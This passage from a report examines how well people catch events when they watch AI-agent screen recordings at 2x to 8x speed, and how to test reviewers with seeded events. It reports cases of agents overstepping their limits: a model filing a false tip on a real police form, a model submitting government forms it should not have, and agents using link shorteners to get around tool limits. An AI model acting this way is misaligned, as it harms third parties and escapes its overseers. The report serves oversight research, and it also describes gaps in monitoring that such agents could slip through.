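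The player makes these decisions using a model in which comprehension falls linearly as speed rises, reaching half at 1.5x for speech and at 6x for everything else. For speech, this is a much larger loss than in Murphy's results, where students at 1.5x kept over 70% of what they would have learned at normal speed.

To estimate which shots matter, the player also searches the web for pictures that match the video's title and gives higher scores to shots that resemble them. This may work for a video called "How to change a tyre", but for a recording called "Car park, Tuesday" it would favour shots that look like an ordinary car park, when the reviewer is looking for anything unusual.

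### Small changes, long pauses and lost time

Motion, information and gaze are proxies for importance, and in a screen recording they can be very poor ones. A 20 × 20 pixel tick box takes up 0.02% of a 1920 × 1080 screen, while scrolling a page can change almost all of it. An adaptive player may therefore slow down for scrolling and speed up when the agent ticks a box agreeing to a yearly subscription.

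A varying speed can do worse than a constant one. If the player treated a motionless dialog box as still footage and ran at 16x, a box that lasted 1.5 seconds in the recording would be on the screen for 94 ms, compared with 188 ms at a constant 8x.

Long pauses can also be evidence. On the Hawaiian fishing boats, reviewers skipped ahead when the line stopped moving, and missed a turtle and a dolphin that the crew was dealing with at the time. Software that cuts still periods could repeat this mistake in every recording. A pause can matter even if nothing is visible, for example when a guard stays away from a desk for 40 minutes or an agent waits a long time before carrying out an instruction.

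At 100x, those 40 minutes pass in 24 seconds, and a viewer who hasn't noticed the change of speed may take them for a short break. According to Kurzhals, viewers don't always notice when an adaptive player changes speed. The thesis tests three ways of showing the speed: a speedometer in the corner, a frame around the picture that changes colour, and stripes like those on an old video recorder in fast-forward. The 24 participants rated how well each display helped them judge the changes, how tiring it was and how much it distracted them. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. When participants had to choose the display that conveyed speed best, 40% chose the speedometer, 36% the stripes and 24% the frame.

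All three displays show the playback speed but not how much time has passed. A reviewer who needs the elapsed time should keep the recording's own clock in view and use software that marks each cut with its length.

### Software that selects or flags capsule images

Medical researchers have tested selective viewing more directly, by counting what readers found. Capsule cameras often take many nearly identical pictures of the same piece of gut, and some software removes the duplicates. *Use of rapid reading software to reduce capsule endoscopy reading times* (Beg, Wronska and colleagues, 2020) tested one such program, Olympus's Omni Mode, at nine European centres. A reader at one centre looked at every image, and a reader at another, chosen at random, used Omni Mode on the same recording.

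SEE-AI, an open-source program, highlights areas that may contain a lesion without removing any images. EMJ's *AI Model Boosted Accuracy in Capsule Endoscopy Detection* reports a 2026 comparison of readings with and without SEE-AI, covering 249 examinations from six hospitals and 1,550 confirmed lesions.

| Software | Hit rate without it | Hit rate with it | Reading time without it | Reading time with it |
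|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Mode | 70% | 75% | 42.5 min | 17.9 min |
| SEE-AI | 86.4% | 98.8% | 17.9 min | 13.7 min |

(Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but it isn't the same as d'.) The rows aren't comparable because the recordings, readers and lists of lesions differed.

Omni Mode saved an average of 24.6 minutes, or 58% of the reading time, although Beg and colleagues give the saving as 40% in their conclusion. Readers who used it missed 539 of the 2,127 known lesions, compared with 647 for readers who saw every image. The doctors' clinical conclusions didn't differ significantly. Removing duplicates therefore seems to have done no harm overall, but these totals don't show whether a missed lesion was in an image the software removed or in one the reader overlooked.

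The two readings of each recording agreed on fewer than half of the known lesions, so both readers probably missed others. If the readers missed lesions independently of each other, the overlap implies a total of about 2,500 lesions, which would lower the hit rates to roughly 59% without Omni Mode and 64% with it. Some lesions are harder for everyone to see, so the true rates could be lower still.

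SEE-AI saved less time but prevented far more misses, reducing missed lesions from about 211 to about 19. Among patients with suspected bleeding in the small bowel, the hit rate for relevant lesions rose from 82.8% to 98.2%. Hit rates don't measure how often the program flagged healthy tissue. The study was retrospective, using examinations from 2007 to 2022, and the researchers want to test the program in routine care.

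SEE-AI looks for eight known categories of lesion, so its results don't show that similar software would find an event it wasn't designed to detect. Highlighting could even make such an event harder to notice by drawing the reviewer's attention to other parts of the picture.

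## Estimating what is missed in agent screen recordings at two to eight times real speed

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people watch recordings of AI agents at different playback speeds, so no measurements exist of the share of events reviewers miss at 2x, 4x or 8x. The miss counts below are estimates based on assumed probabilities.

A few studies come close to measuring what reviewers miss at these speeds. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 runs of phone-operating agents as successes or failures. Their software turns each run's screenshots into a video with adjustable playback speed, but they don't compare the labels by speed. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared two ways of displaying agent runs by measuring how quickly and accurately eight people answered questions about them.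 For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers recruited 44 people to work with a coding agent while smart glasses recorded where they looked. Those participants watched the agent live, so they could not speed it up.

An estimate can start from existing measurements of how agents spend their time and how well people judge agent runs when they review them at their own pace.

### Long waits and quick actions

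An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, sends it to an AI model, waits for the model to choose an action, carries out that action and starts again. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed each part of this loop for two open-source agents, GTA1 and Agent S2, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop computer tasks. The agents spent nearly all their time waiting for models. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and over 40 minutes to set up a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

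Newer agents spend less time waiting. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, five times each. At its low reasoning setting, it averaged 89.5 seconds per task, including 75.7 seconds for the model and the agent's processing.

| Agent | Waiting for the agent to decide (measured) | Everything else (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1, 2025 | 99% | 1% |
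| Agent S2, 2025 | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 85% | 15% |

The last column doesn't measure quite the same thing in each row. For GPT-6 Astra, most of the time shown comes from pauses built into the software. Aggarwal and colleagues timed two widely used systems and found that a click took 2.5 or 2.8 seconds from the command to the next screenshot. About two of those seconds were a fixed pause to let the on-screen program respond. The input itself is very fast. Typing 100 characters took roughly 0.2 seconds on one system and 0.8 on the other.

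Cutting all the waits would shorten GPT-6 Astra's recordings by a factor of 6.5 and GTA1's by a factor of about 94 without speeding up any actions, but it would also remove any screen changes that happened while the agent was thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes OSWorld as largely static and tests agents on a second set of tasks with live dashboards, rotating banners and games, which keep changing while the agent thinks.

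Agents also send their actions in batches. GPT-6 Astra carried out 19 actions per task in about six batches, or about three per batch. Each batch took about 2.4 seconds, including the screenshot. If two of those seconds were the fixed pause, the three actions and the screenshot together took less than half a second.

The average pace of an agent recording is therefore misleading. Nineteen actions in 89.5 seconds is about 13 a minute, which becomes 51 at 4x and 102 at 8x. A reviewer might be able to follow 51 evenly spaced clicks a minute, but in a real recording three actions go by almost at once and then nothing happens for a while.

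*ComponentBench* (2026) found that agents took between 3.7 and 21.5 times as long as people on the same small interface tasks. Most of the extra time falls between actions, so watching at 4x does not simply bring an agent back to human pace. The actions can already be faster than a person's, and 4x playback speeds them up further.

People most want to speed up recordings that are longer than these. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of tasks, average times ranged from 14 to 80 minutes, depending on the agent and its settings.

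### Screenshots and video

A screen video records many frames a second whether or not anything happens, but many agent recordings contain only the screenshots the agent used. For GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, that is about one screenshot per batch, or one every 15 seconds.

A recording made from screenshots taken after each batch of actions leaves out the steps within the batch. If the agent clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter in one batch, the next screenshot shows the result of all three. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend batching to save time wherever the agent doesn't need to see the intermediate steps, but a reviewer may well need to see them.

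Playing screenshots as a video also changes what playback speed means. If the software shows each screenshot for one second and the screenshots were taken 15 seconds apart, the "1x" setting plays the recording at about 15x real speed. At "4x", each screenshot appears for a quarter of a second, and each second of viewing covers 60 seconds of the agent's work. The clock check from the first section will also reveal this.

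Some systems take pictures more often. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* tests one that samples three frames a second between the agent's steps, then chooses which to keep, partly by how much the pixels have changed. The sampling is meant to help the agent notice changes, but a recording of all the samples would also suit a reviewer much better than one picture every 15 seconds. A recording of only the chosen frames could still miss a ticked checkbox, because it changes few pixels.

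A screenshot can also come too early to show an action's effect. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and computer that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialogue, but the screenshot didn't show it. The agent only requested another screenshot, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialogue open. A reviewer looking at the two screenshots might think that the agent's action had failed, or that the dialogue had opened by itself.

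With a connection that fast, ticking a box and clicking "Submit" could together take around 55 milliseconds. A video at 30 frames a second would show the ticked box in one or two frames, even at real speed.

### Why camera footage is a poor guide

In camera footage, movement usually gives the viewer some warning, as when a person walks into the picture and crosses it. On a computer screen, however, one page replaces another between one frame and the next, and the pointer may jump straight to a button.

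This makes frame skipping less harmful than it is with camera footage. At high speed, the reviewer mainly loses viewing time, as with the dialogue box in the first section. In that respect, an agent recording resembles capsule endoscopy, where doctors also judge a rapid series of still pictures.

The amount of text matters more. A viewer can recognise a red car at a glance, but has to read "Share with team" and "Share with anyone" to tell them apart.

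Some actions never appear on screen. Copying a password with a keyboard shortcut may change nothing visible, and a program can send data or alter a setting in the background while the same window stays open. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five automated judging methods, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, had judged incorrectly. In seven of these runs, the judges missed that the agent had completed the task, and the screenshots did not clearly show the change. A harmful change could be just as hard to see, and watching at 1x would not help.

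### How well people judge agent runs at their own pace

Even without time pressure, people don't always agree about what an agent did. In Wang and colleagues' study, two to four annotators judged each run independently. They could read the agent's reasoning, step through the screenshots before and after each action, and watch the video. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 88.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare this with 89.3% agreement on part of AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of web-agent runs.

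Other projects report higher agreement. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students labelled runs by three computer-operating agents, and a second annotator relabelled 30% of the runs. Agreement ranged from 89.2% to 98.6%. For *Hippo* (2026), two people reviewed 200 web-agent runs that an automatic checker had accepted, and they agreed on whether the success was real or lucky in 195 of them.

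Raw agreement is high whenever nearly all the runs have the same outcome. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agent with 98.6% agreement had a kappa of 0.86. The kappa formula implies that two people guessing at random, but giving each answer as often as the raters did, would have agreed on about 90% of its runs. *Hippo* had slightly lower agreement but a kappa of 0.95, because guessing would have produced only about 50% agreement.

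Agreement also isn't accuracy. If two people are each right with probability a, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, then

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

| Source | Agreement (measured) | Accuracy of each person (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 88.4% | 94% |
| AgentRewardBench | 89.3% | 94% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, lowest of three agents | 89.2% | 94% |
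| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, highest of three agents | 98.6% | 99% |
| *Hippo* | 97.5% | 99% |

These accuracies are probably too high. People tend to overlook the same small details, and when both annotators miss something, they agree.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a recheck of AgentRewardBench in which an expert reviewed 30 of the best-looking runs that the original annotators had counted as successes, and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and another expert might have judged some of the runs differently.

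All of these people were judging whether a whole run succeeded, which is easier than finding every event in it because the last few screens often show the outcome. Wang and colleagues tested whether an automated judge did better with pictures chosen around important actions, since evenly spaced ones might miss a brief confirmation message. With eight pictures per run, accuracy was 89.3% for the chosen pictures and 89.6% for the evenly spaced ones. Brief messages evidently rarely decide whether a task succeeded, but they can still matter a great deal to someone checking what else the agent did.

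*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people using a computer-operating agent missed small errors that had large effects on the result. In one task, only three participants noticed that an aquarium charged different prices on different days. Participants also expected to do other things while such an agent worked.

The published baseline for judging the outcome of a run is around 94% to 99%, perhaps less. No comparable figure exists for noticing a single event, so any estimate for 8x also has to assume a hit rate for 1x.

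### Three hypothetical events

Suppose a reviewer watches a full video of an agent's screen, recorded at 30 frames a second, in which three things happen. The agent opens the wrong page and stays there for 60 seconds. A 30-word warning appears for 8 seconds. The agent changes a tick box half a second before the page closes.

| | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the wrong page is on screen | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 7.5 s |
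| Time the warning is on screen | 8 s | 4 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Words of the warning an average reader can read | All 30 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Time the changed tick box is on screen | 500 ms | 250 ms | 125 ms | 63 ms |

These figures are calculated. They give the time available, which isn't the same as the chance that somebody notices.

**The wrong page.** At 8x, a minute on the wrong page lasts 7.5 seconds, which is long enough to look at it, so speed alone shouldn't hide this event. The reviewer may still not realise that the page is wrong. A shopping site is obvious at a glance when the agent should be in a spreadsheet, but last year's price list may differ from this year's by only two digits in a heading. At GPT-6 Astra's average pace, the agent would also carry out about 13 actions during that minute, and the reviewer would have to take them in during the same 7.5 seconds.

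**The warning.** Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. The calculation is

words read = seconds on screen × words per minute ÷ 60

At that rate, 30 words take about 7.6 seconds, so an average reader can only just finish the warning at real speed. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, which takes its range from Brysbaert's work. A reader at the slow end would get through about 23 words at 1x and 6 at 4x, while one at the fast end would get through 10 at 4x.

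Here is an invented warning of exactly 30 words:

"Changes to this folder apply to everyone who can open it. If you continue, 214 files will be removed from all devices and nobody will be able to restore them."

At 8x, an average reader gets as far as "Changes to this folder" before the warning closes. At 4x, the reader reaches "apply to everyone who". At 2x, the reader reaches "214 files" but misses the next words, which explain what will happen to those files.

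Even this estimate assumes that the reader is looking at the first word when the warning appears. If it takes half a second to find the box and start reading, the reader has time for only two words at 8x. But people don't have to read a warning from the beginning. Someone who spots the word "removed" can pause or go back and read the warning at their own pace.

**The tick box.** Half a second between the tick and the click that closes the page is about right for an agent that works in batches, since both actions would be in the same batch. On a 60 Hz display, the changed box would appear in about 15 frames at 2x, 7 at 4x and 4 at 8x. The box is small and still, and the whole page then vanishes, which draws attention away from where the box was.

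The type of recording matters more than speed here. With a picture every two seconds, taken at times unrelated to the agent's actions, a changed box that is visible for only half a second would be missing 75% of the time. If the agent takes a screenshot only after each batch of actions, the changed box will be missing every time. An agent that pauses for two seconds after each batch can tick a box and close the page half a second later only if both actions are in the same batch, so the next screenshot is always taken after the page has closed.

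### An estimate for ten events

Suppose a recording contains three wrong pages, three warnings and four changed tick boxes. The next table gives the chance of catching one event of each type. These chances are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Each cell lists the optimistic value first and the pessimistic value second.

| Chance of catching one event (assumed) | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
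| Wrong page | 95% / 90% | 95% / 80% | 95% / 70% | 90% / 50% |
| Warning | 95% / 70% | 85% / 50% | 75% / 30% | 60% / 10% |
| Tick box | 70% / 20% | 60% / 10% | 40% / 5% | 20% / 0% |

The optimistic estimate assumes a reviewer who knows the agent's task well, has been told to look for warnings and changed settings, and pauses whenever a dialog box opens. The pessimistic estimate assumes a reviewer who has been told only to report problems and never pauses.

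The optimistic estimates of how often reviewers notice a wrong page barely fall as playback speeds up, because the page stays on screen for several seconds even at 8x. The pessimistic estimates fall to 50%, on the assumption that the page looks plausible and the reviewer is struggling to keep up with everything else.

The pessimistic estimates for warnings at 2x and above roughly follow the share of the text that an average reader can finish, which is 53% at 2x, 26% at 4x and 13% at 8x. The optimistic estimates are higher because they assume the reviewer only has to notice the warning box and stop the recording.

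The estimates for tick boxes have the least evidence behind them. The optimistic miss rates, 40% at 2x and 60% at 4x, are within the range of 25% to 75% that Wood and Simons report for a small square shown for 200 ms. The pessimistic rates are well above that range because the agent changes something already on the page instead of adding a new object, and the page then disappears.

The expected number of misses is the number of events of each type multiplied by the chance of missing one. At 4x, the hopeful estimate is

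3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.3

| Expected misses out of ten (estimated) | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| High estimate | 4.4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Extra misses compared with 1x | – | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.4 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

On these assumptions, a reviewer misses three to seven of the ten events at 4x and five to eight at 8x. The numbers chosen make the 8x range narrower than the other rows would suggest, so its narrowness isn't evidence that the effect of speed is well known. Some of the misses at 8x would happen even at real speed, and in the high estimate more than half would.

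The chance of catching a tick box affects the estimates most. Tick boxes account for the largest share of the misses in every column of both estimates. At 2x, they also account for 2.0 of the 3.5-event difference between the low and high estimates. At 4x, warnings account for almost as much of the difference as tick boxes do, and at 8x they account for more, because reviewers miss most of the tick boxes in both estimates at that speed.

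The estimate depends more on the mix of events than on any of these probabilities. At 4x, ten wrong pages would produce between 0.5 and 3 misses, while ten tick boxes would produce between 6 and 9.5. A reviewer who knows what kinds of mistake an agent tends to make could replace the counts of three, three and four with better numbers, which would probably improve the estimate more than adjusting the percentages.

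If screenshots are taken only after each batch, nobody can see the changed tick boxes, so all four count as misses at any speed. If the screenshots still show the pages and the warnings, the low estimate becomes 4.3 misses at 1x and 5.5 at 8x. Reviewers watching at real speed instead of 8x would then catch about one more event, but the viewing would take eight times as long.

A written log of the agent's actions would help more. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at its high setting carried out about 149 actions in a 15-minute run. At eight words per action, the log would be around 1,200 words long and take an average reader five minutes. Watching the run at 4x takes almost four minutes, but the log includes the tick box even when no picture does.

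Logs also have gaps. An entry may record only the position of a click, such as 640 pixels from the left and 400 from the top. The reviewer then has to check the last screenshot before the click to see what was there. That screenshot won't show it if an earlier action in the same batch opened a new page. A log that names the button or box would avoid this problem.

### When the event is a single form

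Counting misses treats all ten events as equally important, but in a real recording one of them may matter more than the rest combined. The chance of catching all ten is also much lower than the chance of catching any particular one. If each event is caught or missed independently, the hopeful reviewer catches all ten about 18% of the time at 1x, 7% at 2x and 1% at 4x.

A serious event can be small, as a case from 2026 shows. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled out a form there, saying it might have information about one of the killings.

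The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The practical harm was therefore small, but a false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes.

Fortune doesn't report how long the form was on the screen, or whether the model was using a visible browser at all, so the case provides no figures for the tables above. It does show that the whole act can be a single form submission. Web agents often fill in forms, so the movement on the screen wouldn't have looked unusual. A reviewer would have had to read the page and realise that it belonged to a real police force.

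Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the effects of the cases found so far as minimal. Fortune mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A recording of that run could look entirely correct until the last click, and a reviewer who followed every earlier step at 8x might still miss that click.

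The other kinds of behaviour on Anthropic's list would be harder still to see. They include running commands on a server through a software flaw, and using link shorteners to get around the limits of a tool that fetches web pages. An agent can do both without opening a window, so a screen recording may contain no trace of either.

If the agent's software logs the site address and the text sent for each form submission, a reviewer can read every submission in full and use faster playback only for the rest of the recording.

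## Testing reviewers before setting a speed

The miss counts in the previous section depend on assumed probabilities. A team that reviews a lot of footage can measure its own probabilities by placing known events, called seeded events, in a recording and checking whether reviewers find them.

### Why asking reviewers is not enough

People judge video speed poorly, and their impressions are an unreliable guide to what they miss. Asking reviewers which speed feels comfortable would be easier than testing them, but it can't replace the test.

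de’Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017), in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, showed 125 students ten minutes of a match. For 100 of them, the video ran 4% or 12% too fast or too slow. None of the 100 mentioned the speed when asked if anything had seemed strange, even when the question suggested motion as a possibility. When asked directly whether the video had been too slow or too fast, they did no better than chance.

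In a second experiment, 100 students judged the speed of 56 short clips. When paying attention to speed, they could reliably notice changes as small as about 9%. The first experiment's estimate was roughly 18%, but it was very uncertain. Students who knew more about soccer did no better.

Despite these results, reviewers can tell that footage is playing fast at 4x. But footage can look natural at the wrong speed, so a test should take the speed from the recording's clock.

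People also misjudge larger changes in speed. In *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025), 177 people watched short clips of everyday actions, such as pouring tea. On average, they judged clips playing at 2.3x to be playing at about 1.8x. They also underestimated how long the original action had taken, by 22% when they typed an estimate and 37% when they held down a key for as long as they thought it had lasted. Most of this error wasn't due to the speed, since they underestimated by 17% and 28% at 1x.

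The speed that looks natural also depends on the content. In *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* (Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati, 2018), twelve people adjusted clips until the speed looked right. On average, they set a clip of a man dribbling a ball 3% too fast and a clip of waves 25% too fast. Screen recordings contain few movements with a familiar natural speed, so they may be at least as hard to judge.

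People tend not to notice when a film skips slightly forward or backward, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Now you don't see me, and now you still don't see me*.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether reviewers' confidence matches how well they detect events at different playback speeds. The closest evidence comes from studies of lectures and eyewitnesses.

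Murphy and colleagues asked students to predict their test scores after watching a lecture. All the figures here are measured:

| Playback speed | Predicted score, same day | Actual score, same day | Predicted score, a week later | Actual score, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 54% | 65% | 36% | 59% |
| 1.5x | 49% | 60% | 35% | 54% |
| 2x | 48% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| 2.5x | 43% | 55% | 35% | 50% |

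For the same-day test, the students' predicted scores fell by 11 points between 1x and 2.5x, and their actual scores fell by 10, so as a group they anticipated the loss. For the later test, they predicted almost no loss at 2.5x, but their scores fell by 9 points. These averages don't show whether any individual student knew what they had missed.

Faster playback can also lower confidence without lowering performance. In *Video Speed and Interruptions in an Online Learning Environment* (Keehr, 2019), students who watched at 1.5x without interruptions were less confident than those who watched at 1x, although the higher speed did not impair their learning.

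Eyewitness research gives more reason to trust confident reports. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes an experiment by Palmer and colleagues in which witnesses saw a person for either 5 or 90 seconds. The shorter view led to fewer correct identifications, but highly confident witnesses were very accurate at both durations. Confidence may not be as reliable when the view is poor. *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship* cites research in which confidence matched accuracy well at 3 metres but not at 10 or 20.

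So a reviewer who confidently reports something at high speed may well be right. But when reviewers miss an event, they can only offer their confidence that nothing happened, and people tend to be too sure of that. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* describes a study by Levin and colleagues in which most people said they would notice changes that most viewers had missed in earlier experiments.

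### Choosing and planting the events

The test begins with a list of the events that matter and the shortest time each one stays visible in real recordings. Average times can be misleading. If warnings usually stay up for eight seconds but sometimes for only two, a reviewer watching at 8x has a quarter of a second to notice the shortest ones. Some of the events seeded in the test footage should be as short as the shortest real ones.

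The most realistic way to make a test recording of an agent is to run it in a test account and tell it to make the mistake, so that the pointer, clock and windows behave as usual. Pasting a warning into an existing video is quicker but can leave visible signs of editing.

Airports test security staff with threat image projection, which adds X-ray pictures of weapons and bombs to images of passengers' belongings, but the results can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from their airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

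Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the planted images. If they caught every unrealistic one, their calculated detection rate for the others was only 82%. Before a test, someone who didn't create the planted events should try to pick them out from a mix of planted and genuine ones.

The organisers also need to stop reports of seeded events from setting off a real investigation. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 100 mammograms in the normal work of a hospital's radiologists and kept the results out of the official records. They told a radiologist about a planted case only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it.

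### Assigning the speeds

Reviewers should watch at 1x as well as the faster speeds. The order of the speeds also matters. After watching a lot of slow-motion video, people briefly see slow motion as normal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Too Fast, Too Slow*. In the soccer study, the smallest speed change people could detect was 7.5% if they saw the clips in one order and 10.4% if they saw them in reverse.

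This schedule balances the order for four groups of reviewers:

| | Recording A | Recording B | Recording C | Recording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1x | 2x | 8x | 4x |
| Group 2 | 2x | 4x | 1x | 8x |
| Group 3 | 4x | 8x | 2x | 1x |
| Group 4 | 8x | 1x | 4x | 2x |

Every reviewer watches recordings A to D in order. Each recording appears at every speed, and each speed comes directly after every other speed exactly once. No reviewer sees a recording twice, so nobody can remember where the events were.

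Suppose each recording lasts two hours and contains 25 seeded warnings. Watching all four takes a reviewer 3 hours 45 minutes, not counting pauses. With two reviewers in each group, the test takes 30 hours of viewing and produces 200 results at each speed.

However, reviewers may normally see warnings far less often than every five minutes. With five warnings per recording, collecting the same number of results would take 40 reviewers and 150 hours.

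### What to record

For each report, reviewers should note the time in the recording and describe what they saw. Without the description, a lucky button press could count as a hit, as could easily happen in the Stuttgart experiment.

Someone then has to check every report that doesn't match a seeded event, because ordinary recordings can contain real problems that nobody knew about. Any of these reports that don't describe a real problem are false alarms, and the organisers need to count them to interpret any change in the hit rate.

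The time record should include pauses and rewinds. *Is Faster Better?* criticises many earlier studies of faster playback for ignoring them. The speed a reviewer really achieves is

effective speed = length of recording ÷ total time spent

A two-hour recording takes 15 minutes to play at 8x, but if the reviewer spends another 10 minutes pausing and rewinding, the effective speed is 4.8x. If the same recording needs only two extra minutes at 4x, the review takes 32 minutes. Going from 4x to 8x then saves 7 minutes, rather than the 15 expected from playback time alone.

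### How many events a test needs

Small tests can detect only large differences. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of events needed at each speed is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Hit rates to tell apart | Seeded events needed at each speed (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |
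| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

These numbers apply to one type of event, and they assume that every result is independent. In practice, results from the same reviewer tend to be alike, because some people are better at the task than others. To allow for this when estimating the hit rate at one speed, divide the number of results by

1 + (results per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's results

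In the schedule above, each of the eight reviewers provides 25 results at each speed. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, the 200 results carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Comparisons between speeds are less affected, because a weak reviewer lowers the hit rate at every speed. If the total number of results is fixed, it's better to have more reviewers with fewer events each.

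A perfect score can also mislead. A reviewer who misses 10% of events has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 events isn't enough to confidently rule out a miss rate of about 10%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of events, so lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 events without a miss.

### From hit rates to a speed limit

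The next step is to fit a curve to the hit rates for each type of event. A common choice is the logistic curve:

hit rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ playback speed)))

The number a sets the hit rate at 1x, and b sets how quickly that rate falls each time the speed doubles. In their second experiment, de'Sperati and Baud Bovy used a logistic curve with a separate height and slope for each viewer. This allows for differences between viewers that a single curve through the combined results would hide.

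The hit rates below are invented but follow logistic curves. Suppose the team wants to catch at least 85% of each type of event.

| Event | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x | Fastest speed for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | 98% | 97% | 96% | 94% | At least 8x |
| Warning | 95% | 90% | 80% | 65% | About 3x |
| Changed tick box | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | None of those tested |

For warnings, a is 3 and b is 0.8, and the curve falls to 85% at about 3x. For wrong pages, the curve wouldn't fall to 85% until about 50x, but the test provides no evidence about speeds above 8x, so 8x should be the limit.

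The playback speed depends on the hardest event reviewers must catch. If they have to catch changed tick boxes, even real speed isn't good enough, and the team needs another method, such as a log of the agent's actions. If the log covers tick boxes, warnings become the hardest events reviewers still have to catch.

Even then, 3x may be too fast. If reviewers caught 180 of 200 warnings at 2x, their true hit rate at that speed is probably between 85% and 93%. If they caught 160 of 200 at 4x, it is probably between 74% and 85%. A team that wants to be reasonably sure of catching 85% should choose 2x.

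### One slow pass or two fast ones

Watching footage twice at 8x takes as long as watching it once at 4x. Whether reviewers catch more that way depends on whether they miss the same events both times.

If one pass at 2x misses 20% of events and a second pass independently misses 20%, the two together miss 4%. But if both passes miss the same hard-to-spot events, the two together still miss 20%.

To measure the overlap, have two reviewers watch the same seeded recordings at the same speed. Then count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer also missed:

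combined miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second repeats

For example, with 200 seeded events and 40 misses by each reviewer:

| Overlap | Events both reviewers missed | Share of first reviewer's misses repeated | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 8 | 20% | 4% |
| Large | 28 | 70% | 14% |
| Complete | 40 | 100% | 20% |

Two fast passes catch more than one slow pass if the second reviewer repeats less than a certain share of the first one's misses. That limit is the slow miss rate divided by the fast one. In the invented results for warnings, reviewers miss 20% at 4x and 35% at 8x, so the limit is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. Two independent passes at 8x would miss about 12% of warnings. But if the second reviewer repeated 70% of the first one's misses, the two would miss about 25%, which is worse than a single pass at 4x.

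The mammogram study suggests that reviewers miss some events that are visible enough to detect. Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers during normal work. In a later test, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But the later test was easier in other ways, so its results overstate how many more cancers a second reader would find in normal work.

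Direct evidence on using two searchers is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which using two searchers reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it didn't. Giving the two reviewers different instructions, such as having one watch for messages and the other for changed settings, might reduce the overlap in what they miss. Two reviewers will usually produce more false alarms than one.

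### Ways a test can flatter reviewers

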